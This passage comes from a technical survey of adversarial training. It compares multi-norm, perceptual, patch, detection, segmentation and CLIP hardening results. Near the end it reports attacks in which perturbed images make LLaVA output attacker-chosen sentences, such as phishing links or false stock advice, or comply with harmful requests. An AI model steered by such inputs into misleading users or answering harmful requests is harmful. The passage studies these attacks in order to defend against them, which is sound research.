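maximum loss = max over i of max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

average loss = (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

If the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks raise an image's loss to 1.2, 0.6 and 2.1, training on the maximum loss uses only the L1 version. Training on the average loss, which is 1.3, uses all three versions. The maximum loss corresponds to union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack. Both methods require a complete attack for each norm, so training on three norms takes about three times as long as training on one.

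Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the attacks into one in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Their method, multi steepest descent, does the following at each attack step:

1. Compute the gradient once at the current image.
2. Try an L∞ step, an L2 step and an L1 step from there. The L1 step changes only the values with the largest gradient entries.
3. Project each result back into its own perturbation set.
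4. Keep the version with the highest loss.

The attack can switch norms between steps, and training takes about twice as long as for a single norm. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues measured 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for the average loss and 34.9% for the maximum loss.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, showed that training can leave out the L2 attack. Take a linear classifier with margin m that resists both other attacks, so that ε∞‖w‖₁ and ε₁·max|wᵢ| are both below m. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest weight, the classifier also resists every L2 attack up to

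ε₂ = √(ε₁ · ε∞)

For the usual budgets this is √(12 × 0.0314) ≈ 0.61, which covers the L2 budget of 0.5. Deep networks are not linear, but in experiments, different pairs of L1 and L∞ budgets with the same ε₂ gave similar L2 robustness.

Extreme-norm training therefore runs only one attack per batch, either L1 or L∞. It picks each norm with probability proportional to the network's recent error rate under that norm. If the network has recently misclassified 60% of images under L∞ and 40% under L1, the next batch gets an L∞ attack with probability 0.6. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks that Croce and Hein trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested with the two PGD searches from AutoAttack. The times come from a separate fine-tuning run on the same architecture.

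| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | – |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | – |
| Random norm per batch | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Average loss | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
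| Maximum loss | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| Extreme norms | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

Every combined method beats the single-norm networks on the union by at least 18 points, but under each norm it does worse than the network trained on that norm alone. The maximum loss is 2.4 points worse under L∞, 2.7 under L2 and 10.9 under L1. Extreme-norm training is 5.1, 2.3 and 6.5 points worse, respectively, and uses about a third of the compute. The average loss is almost as good under L2 but more than 7 points worse under each of the other two norms.

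Multi steepest descent has no advantage over the maximum loss here, although it did in 2019. The difference may come from tuning. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues found that the maximum loss exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of the settings they tried, while multi steepest descent, their own method, exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

Developers can also fine-tune a network trained against one type of attack to resist several. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a very large L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network for three epochs, which raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered its L∞ accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning raised a small transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

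Training on several norms can also produce gradient masking. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh reached only 52.4% union accuracy, although networks trained on a single norm had at least 71.8% accuracy on that norm. The cause is the brightness thresholds that L∞ training produces on MNIST. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a single pixel over the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD doesn't find the attack, while gradient-free attacks do. The networks trained on all three norms had also learned these thresholds, even though their training used multi-step attacks.

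These methods are still the usual points of comparison, and both *Generalist++* and *S2O* build on this line of work. *S2O* (2026) adds a regularisation term based on second-order statistics of the weights to a newer multi-norm method. It reports the best union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets, with L∞ limits of 2/255 and 8/255. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with the average loss, multi steepest descent and extreme-norm training, but its "union" score is the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy. A network with 50% accuracy under one attack type and 70% under the other would score 60%, although its true union accuracy could not exceed 50%.

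### Shifts and rotations

Moving a picture by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but wherever a dark area meets a light one, pixel values can change by most of the brightness range. Small shifts therefore lie far outside the usual L∞ set. Tramèr and Boneh attacked CIFAR-10 networks by trying combinations of shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees:

| Training | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | Shifts and rotations | Union |
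|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Shifts and rotations | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Both, maximum loss | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Training against either one gives almost no protection against the other, but one network can learn to resist both with a moderate loss in performance. That network classified every attacked training image correctly, so its remaining errors come from poor generalisation to new images.

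An attacker can also combine the two, for example by using half of the rotation range and half of the L∞ budget. Such mixtures lowered the last network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes had a smaller effect on a network trained on both, lowering its accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, a weighted mixture of two norm-bounded changes never does more damage than the more harmful of the two alone, and deep networks seem to behave almost linearly over these distances. This doesn't hold for mixtures that include rotations, so resisting each attack separately isn't enough. Attackers can mix changes to 3D points in a similar way.

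### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover many kinds of change with one perturbation set, made up of the changes that people don't notice. To measure how different two images look, they used a distance called LPIPS:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) lists the activations in the layers of an image classifier, normalised so that large layers don't dominate. To test LPIPS distance, online participants were shown an original image and an attacked one for a second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the share who noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed from AlexNet's activations.

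Perceptual adversarial training uses the ordinary min-max objective with the limit d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Because projecting onto this set is difficult, the attack maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows outside it. Either AlexNet or the network being trained can compute the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2. The warping attack moves pixels by small, smoothly varying amounts. The last column covers a long attack within an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

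| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union of these four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, maximum loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
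| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training matches or beats the maximum loss on the union of the four attacks, without training on any of them and in a quarter of the time. A network trained this way with the AlexNet distance even resists warping better than one trained on warping, but its clean accuracy is 15 points below the L∞-trained network's, and its L∞ accuracy is 20 points lower.

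On 100 ImageNet classes the advantage is larger. Perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy under the union of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training, and its clean accuracy was only 2.7 points lower. But the long perceptual attack, which searches thoroughly within a perceptual budget, cut accuracy to 2.4%.

### Patches and other unseen attacks

An adversarial patch is a small, clearly visible rectangle whose contents the attacker chooses freely. The attacker can print it and stick it on an object. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, but the L1 norm of the change can reach 75, more than six times the usual L1 budget.

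Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained networks against attacks that optimise both the position and the contents of a patch. The networks became significantly more robust to patches on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of German traffic signs, without losing accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training usually reduces this accuracy. A likely reason it did not here is that a patch leaves most of the image unchanged, so the network can still use fine detail elsewhere.

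Networks trained on norm-bounded attacks also gain some protection from patches. Croce and Hein attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with changes the networks had not been trained on. All the networks in the table are wide except the perceptually trained ResNet-50 of Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Change | Ordinary | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Perceptual | Extreme norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 83.5% | 82.6% | 79.1% |
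| A few pixels | 0.1% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 40.9% | 23.3% | 39.5% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 41.3% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Frame around the image | 2.6% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 30.5% |
| Adversarial fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 53.5% | 34.8% |
| Adversarial snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 22.1% | 20.6% | 25.6% | 33.4% |
| Gabor noise (striped texture) | 35.0% | 52.5% | 43.5% | 41.2% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
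| Elastic warping | 0.2% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 53.3% | 53.5% | 58.6% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 0.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 13.7% | 38.7% |
| Union of the eight attacks | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 15.9% |

L1 training helps most against patches and changes to a few pixels, which, like L1 attacks, are concentrated in a small part of the image. L∞ training helps most against warping and snow. Extreme-norm training gives the best union accuracy of these networks, but an attacker who can choose among the eight attacks still succeeds on 84% of images. The ordinary network does better under adversarial fog than all the networks trained on norm-bounded attacks.

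### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

Developers rarely know which attacks they will face. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who altered pixels in their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on earlier ads. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, therefore tests networks on attacks reserved for evaluation. Most of these attacks use PGD to adjust the settings of a visual effect instead of the pixels. In the snow attack, for instance, PGD adjusts the intensity and direction of simulated snowflakes.

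The 2019 version averages the score described earlier over six attacks: L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. L∞ training with a budget of 4/255 raised the average from 14.0 to 42.3. A budget of 32/255 raised it only to 31.8 but gave a higher score under L∞ attacks, so a developer who tested only with those attacks would have preferred the network that was weaker on average against the other six. L2 training did better, with an average of 50.7. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the compute and raised the average only to 50.9.

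Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the benchmark in 2023 under the same title. It now uses eight core attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reports plain average accuracy:

| Network and training | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | Mean of eight unseen attacks | Hardest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
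| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, L∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The best network in the table, DINOv2, had no adversarial training. It learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images. A DINOv2 model also came first in the tests by Zimmerli and colleagues. Better general training therefore helps against unfamiliar changes, but it does not replace adversarial training under L∞, where DINOv2 is far behind the adversarially trained ConvNeXt and ViT networks. The averages overstate how well every model would resist a real attacker, who would choose the attack that works best.

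Combining adversarial training with data augmentation looks promising. PixMix, which blends other pictures into the training images, raised the average accuracy of an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 37.3% to 45.1% and its clean accuracy by 2 points. Perceptual training also helped on a 100-class version of the benchmark, where it scored 26.2% against 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. This lead was modest compared with the large gains on the attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues chose.

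### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

CIFAR-10-C is a standard test of natural corruptions, which are not chosen to fool the network. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes such as compression to the CIFAR-10 test images. In Croce and Hein's comparison, an ordinary network had 71.6% accuracy on it, an L∞-trained one 72.6% and an L2-trained one 79.2%. The adversarially trained networks had lower accuracy on clean images, so the drop in accuracy from corruption was much smaller for them.

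The average combines gains on some image changes with losses on others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) reports that adversarial training improves accuracy under every kind of noise and many kinds of blur but lowers it under fog and reduced contrast. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy fell from 85.66% to 55.29%.

One explanation for why adversarial training helps against noise and blur is that it makes a network rely more on low spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves of different widths. Broad, low-frequency waves make up large light and dark areas, and narrow, high-frequency waves make up edges and texture. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Random noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it swamps the weak high ones, while blur removes them. Both therefore do less harm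 to a network that relies more on low frequencies.

Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies, which the network depends on after adversarial training. Reduced contrast may also make differences in brightness too small to affect the network's output. If it shrinks a difference of 50 brightness steps to 5, a network trained to ignore changes of up to 8 steps may ignore that difference.

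Training with random Gaussian noise has a similar effect. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that it worked better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C overall, though adversarial training worked better on every kind of blur. Both methods significantly reduced accuracy under severe fog and contrast changes.

Later results are more favourable to adversarial training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that L2 adversarial training beat training with Gaussian noise overall. Adversarial training improved results for each broad group of corruptions, while Gaussian noise made them worse for weather and digital corruptions. Fog and contrast changes were again exceptions, with every method compared lowering accuracy on them. AdvProp had also improved results on corrupted ImageNet images.

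Yin and colleagues found that training on random low-frequency changes made accuracy under fog worse, even though fog is itself largely a low-frequency change. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes this to how much natural images depend on low frequencies, since disturbing them destroys much of what makes a picture recognisable. A network can learn to do without fine texture, but it has little left to use if it also ignores the large shapes.

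*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that adding a norm-bounded perturbation δ to an image cannot represent realistic natural variation, so standard adversarial training doesn't prepare a network for it.

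## Object detectors, segmentation models and vision-language models

An image classifier gives one label per image. An object detector outputs a list of boxes with labels, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a vision-language model matches images with text or answers questions about them. Adversarial training keeps its min-max form for all of these, but the attack has to maximise a different loss. A badly chosen loss makes the attack weak in both training and testing.

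### Two losses in one detector

A detector outputs class probabilities and a box for each object it finds. Researchers score the box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Two 10-by-10-pixel boxes, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. The AP50 score counts a detection as correct if its label is right and its IoU is at least 0.5. It combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, and a perfect detector scores 100.

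Training an object detector minimises the sum of a classification loss and a box loss. Both depend on the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, so an attack on either loss damages both outputs. But Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that the gradients of the two losses often point in opposite directions for the same pixel.

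Suppose that increasing one pixel value by a step raises the classification loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 2. Increasing a second pixel value by a step lowers the classification loss by 2 and raises the box loss by 3. A one-step attack on the sum of the two losses increases both values, which raises each loss by 1. An attack on classification alone increases the first value and decreases the second, which raises the classification loss by 5. The box loss falls, but not below zero, so if it started at 1, the total rises by at least 4, compared with 2 for the attack on the sum.

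Zhang and Wang therefore attack the losses separately. For each image, their method does the following:

1. Add a random perturbation within a budget of 8/255.
2. Take one FGSM step from there that raises the classification loss.
3. Take another FGSM step from the same starting point that raises the box loss.
4. Compute the total loss on both attacked images and train on the one where it is higher.

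They tested this on SSD, an early detector, using PASCAL VOC, a photo dataset with 20 object classes. The table gives AP50 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Sum of the losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Boxes only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
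| Whichever gives the higher total | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Choosing between the attacks beats attacking the sum in every column, but clean AP50 is still 24 points below that of the ordinary detector.

### Re-tests and robust backbones

A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage over the sum. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) trained a more modern detector, Faster R-CNN, with each method in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. Under a classification attack, the detector scored 18.2 with Zhang and Wang's method and 19.0 with the sum. One possible reason is that Zhang and Wang trained from scratch, while Li and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean images.

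Another defence, AARD, failed completely. It uses an extra network to recognise attacked images, and its developers had claimed an AP50 of 41.5 under a classification attack. They had tested it with PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. When Li and colleagues used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, AP50 fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector. The extra network detected only large changes, so a series of small steps evaded detection.

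Developers usually start with a backbone trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and apply adversarial training only to the detection data. PASCAL VOC has just 16,551 training images, which is very few for learning robustness. Li and colleagues got the larger gain by starting with a backbone that had already been through adversarial training on ImageNet. They then ran Free adversarial training on the whole detector, with the backbone's learning rate set to a tenth of its usual value so that it would keep its robustness. Full PGD training gave similar results but took 20 times as long.

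The next table shows AP50 before and after a classification attack at 4/255 on MS-COCO, a harder dataset with 80 classes. The first three result columns use a ResNet-50 backbone. The last uses a ConvNeXt-T, which has about as many parameters but is more robust on ImageNet.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone | Same, with ConvNeXt-T |
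|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 → 0.1 | 41.2 → 18.6 | 49.3 → 25.5 | 55.4 → 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 → 1.4 | 35.6 → 17.7 | 46.6 → 25.2 | 53.8 → 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 → 0.2 | 44.8 → 18.4 | 49.1 → 27.7 | 52.0 → 32.0 |

A robust backbone improves both scores for every detector. The three detectors produce boxes in very different ways, but with the same robust backbone they score within 3 points of one another under attack. Adversarial examples also transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone than between detectors of the same design with different backbones. Both results suggest that the backbone matters more for robustness than the parts that produce the boxes.

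The remaining errors are mostly missed objects and background that the detector mistakes for objects. The detectors do worst on small objects. Under attack, the ResNet-50 detectors with robust backbones get only 5 to 7 points for small objects on a stricter score that averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

These detectors were trained on small changes to the whole image, which gives limited protection against printed patches. *PBCAT* (2025) trains on patch attacks instead. On the Inria photographs of people, an FCOS detector trained this way scored 58.0 under a patch attack, 28.1 points more than one with L∞ training. But attackers can adapt to the hardened detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trains a patch against the YOLOv10 detector, hardens the detector against that patch, and repeats the process with a new patch. Patches from later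 rounds also worked better against other detectors, and the study concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough to stop them.

### Segmentation attacks and pixels that are already wrong

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker has to change hundreds of thousands of predictions with one perturbation. The usual score is mean IoU (mIoU), which is the IoU of each class's pixels, averaged over the classes.

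The obvious attack on a segmentation model, PGD on the average cross-entropy of all pixels, works poorly because cross-entropy keeps rising after a pixel is misclassified. For a pixel whose correct class has probability p, the gradient with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p. A pixel that the model still gets right with p = 0.6 contributes 0.4, while one that is already wrong with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99. The attack therefore mostly increases the loss on pixels that are already wrong, which adds no new errors.

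Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, give the two groups different weights:

L = (1 − λ)/(HW) · Σ over correct pixels of Lⱼ + λ/(HW) · Σ over wrong pixels of Lₖ

Here H and W are the image's height and width, and Lⱼ and Lₖ are the cross-entropies of single pixels. The weight changes with the attack step t out of T:

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

In a ten-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.1 at the third and 0.45 at the last. At the third step, the contributions of the two pixels above become 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.10, so the attack concentrates on the pixel that is still classified correctly. Keeping λ at 0 throughout worked less well, because some misclassified pixels became correct again once the attack ignored them.

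Gu and colleagues also used SegPGD for training, leaving half of each batch unaltered. On the Cityscapes street-scene dataset, PSPNet scored 4.0 mIoU under PGD-100 after training with three-step PGD and 13.0 after training with three-step SegPGD. With seven-step attacks in training, the scores were 22.8 and 23.1, so the choice of attack made little difference.

### Segmentation defences under stronger attacks

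An earlier defence, DDC-AT, had seemed robust because its developers tested it with short attacks. Gu and colleagues ran PGD on the DDC-AT developers' published PSPNet for PASCAL VOC and measured 28.5 mIoU after 10 steps but 10.5 after 100.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, reduced the same network to 0.0 at 8/255 and 0.1 at 2/255 using SEA, a segmentation counterpart to AutoAttack. SEA runs three attacks of 300 steps each and combines their worst results. The first attack uses a loss whose gradient shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes more wrong. The second drops wrong pixels from the cross-entropy, and the third does the same but gives more weight to rare classes. All three start with twice the permitted perturbation budget and then reduce the perturbation to fit the permitted one.

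Ignoring misclassified pixels in the loss is the λ = 0 setting that Gu and colleagues had rejected. In the new tests, it lowered pixel accuracy more than any other single attack in 11 of 18 cases, perhaps because the optimiser and the shrinking budget compensate for pixels that become correct again. The differences between attacks can be large. At 12/255, one robust model had 45.3% pixel accuracy under SegPGD and 28.1% under SEA. SEA has no gradient-free attack, so it could still overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients.

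A robust backbone matters even more here than in detection. Croce and colleagues trained the same segmentation network on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 4/255 and measured pixel accuracy under SEA:

| Backbone at the start | PGD steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
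| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% |

Starting from a robust backbone gives about the same result as training six times as long. Clean accuracy also falls surprisingly little from the 93.4% that ordinary training reaches. However, these models look better when measured by pixel accuracy than by mIoU. The mIoU of the best model in the table falls from 75.2 on clean images to 64.9 at 4/255 and 34.6 at 8/255. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, the same method gives 31.7 mIoU on clean images and 17.2 at 4/255.

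A better attack for testing is not necessarily a better one for training. Croce and colleagues trained on their new losses and found no improvement over plain cross-entropy. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared SegPGD training with plain PGD training on two networks and two datasets, using either three or seven attack steps. SegPGD training scored lower under PGD-20 in seven of the eight comparisons.

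Song and colleagues' own attack, EroSeg, starts with pixels that the model classifies correctly with a confidence below 0.8, then raises this threshold at each step to include more confident ones. Training with seven steps of EroSeg beat PGD training by 0.7 to 3.9 points of mIoU under PGD-20 and also gave higher clean scores. But Song and colleagues tested the trained networks with at most 20 steps of PGD. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the Cityscapes network's score fell from 17.3 under PGD-20 to 4.0 under PGD-100, so a lead of a few points at 20 steps is weak evidence of greater robustness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) collects results for published robust models and concludes that they still have a significant gap to close. One adversarially trained PSPNet drops from 74.8 to 17.1 mIoU under ten steps of CosPGD, another attack designed for segmentation.

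### Hardening CLIP with labels: TeCoA

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and a sentence about the same thing get similar embeddings. It can then classify images into classes it never had labelled examples of, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence tₖ for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

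fₖ(φ, x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(tₖ) )

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Since the sentences don't change, an attacker can treat CLIP as an ordinary classifier with logits fₖ and run PGD on the image.

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) hardens the image encoder in the same way as a classifier, using ImageNet's images and labels:

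min over φ of Σᵢ max over ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp f_y(φ, z) / Σₖ exp fₖ(φ, z) )

Here z is the attacked version of image xᵢ and y is its label. The text encoder stays fixed.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses of TeCoA. First, its loss uses only the sentences for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training can distort the embeddings of anything else. Second, the cosine ignores an embedding's length. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every sentence, so the loss is the same for both. But if training changed the first into the second, a language model that takes the embedding directly as input would receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

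### Hardening CLIP without labels: FARE

FARE, the alternative from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, and trains the new one to give attacked images the embeddings that the original gave the clean ones:

L(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖₂²

The clean image is one of the permitted z, so a low loss also keeps clean embeddings close to where they were. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this preserves zero-shot classification too. If an image's embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity with any sentence's embedding changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the image's original embedding. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its cosine similarities change by at most 0.1.

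They adversarially fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder with each method for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. For the table, they ran the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack on each resulting encoder. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used in the training.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
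|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is better on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy, and with the larger perturbation budget in training it is also slightly more robust. Some datasets lose much more accuracy than the average. With training at 4/255, accuracy on pictures of car models falls from the original model's 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA. On satellite images, it falls from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and 22.5% with TeCoA.

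### A hardened encoder inside a language model

LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models that Fox and colleagues attacked, processes images with CLIP's encoder. A small connecting layer passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder. They used a smaller version of LLaVA than Fox and colleagues did and ran 100-step attacks with several correct captions or answers as the labels. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and scores can exceed 100.

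| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, 4/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

On clean images, LLaVA with a FARE encoder scores fairly close to the original, while with TeCoA its score drops roughly twice as much or more. All four hardened encoders greatly improve LLaVA's scores under attack, but it still loses about half of its clean score or more with each of them.

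The protection is much stronger against an attacker who wants the model to output one exact sentence, such as false advice to sell stocks or a link to a phishing site. Schlarmann and colleagues tested six such target sentences on 25 images each, using 10,000 attack steps. With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence every time, even with perturbations of 2/255. With either encoder hardened at 4/255, it never produced the sentence for perturbations up to 4/255. These results are consistent with the lower scores in the table, because steering a model to one long sentence is much harder than making its answer wrong.

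Hardening also made LLaVA wrong more often about whether an object was in a picture. Its F1 score on this task, where 100 is perfect, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both at 4/255. Attacked images can also make a model answer harmful requests. With images attacked at 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE, close to the 13 with unaltered images. At 64/255, the figures were 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because stronger attacks of this kind may appear. The defence does not protect against attacks through the text.

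### Newer fine-tuning methods

Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on training settings. TeCoA originally used two-step PGD at 1/255, and Schlarmann and colleagues got better results from it with ten steps and a different optimiser. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses their settings for its comparison. It also notes that TGA-ZSR, which adds guidance from the model's attention, was developed on 64 by 64 pixel images and does worse with the same settings on ImageNet.

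FARE remains a strong baseline. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) used eight methods to fine-tune a smaller CLIP on captioned web images. FARE had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on nearly every test, and the study's own method beat FARE on all but one test, usually by a few points.

Another problem arises when a developer fine-tunes CLIP for one task but also wants it to handle unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) measured how far different fine-tuning methods move CLIP's weights, relative to their original length. TeCoA moved them by 47% and FARE by 43%, and methods that moved them by more than 30% reduced zero-shot accuracy by over 15%. Methods designed to preserve CLIP's general abilities moved the weights much less but left it with almost no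 robustness to PGD.

Their method, GRACE, freezes the original weight matrices W₀ and trains only a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

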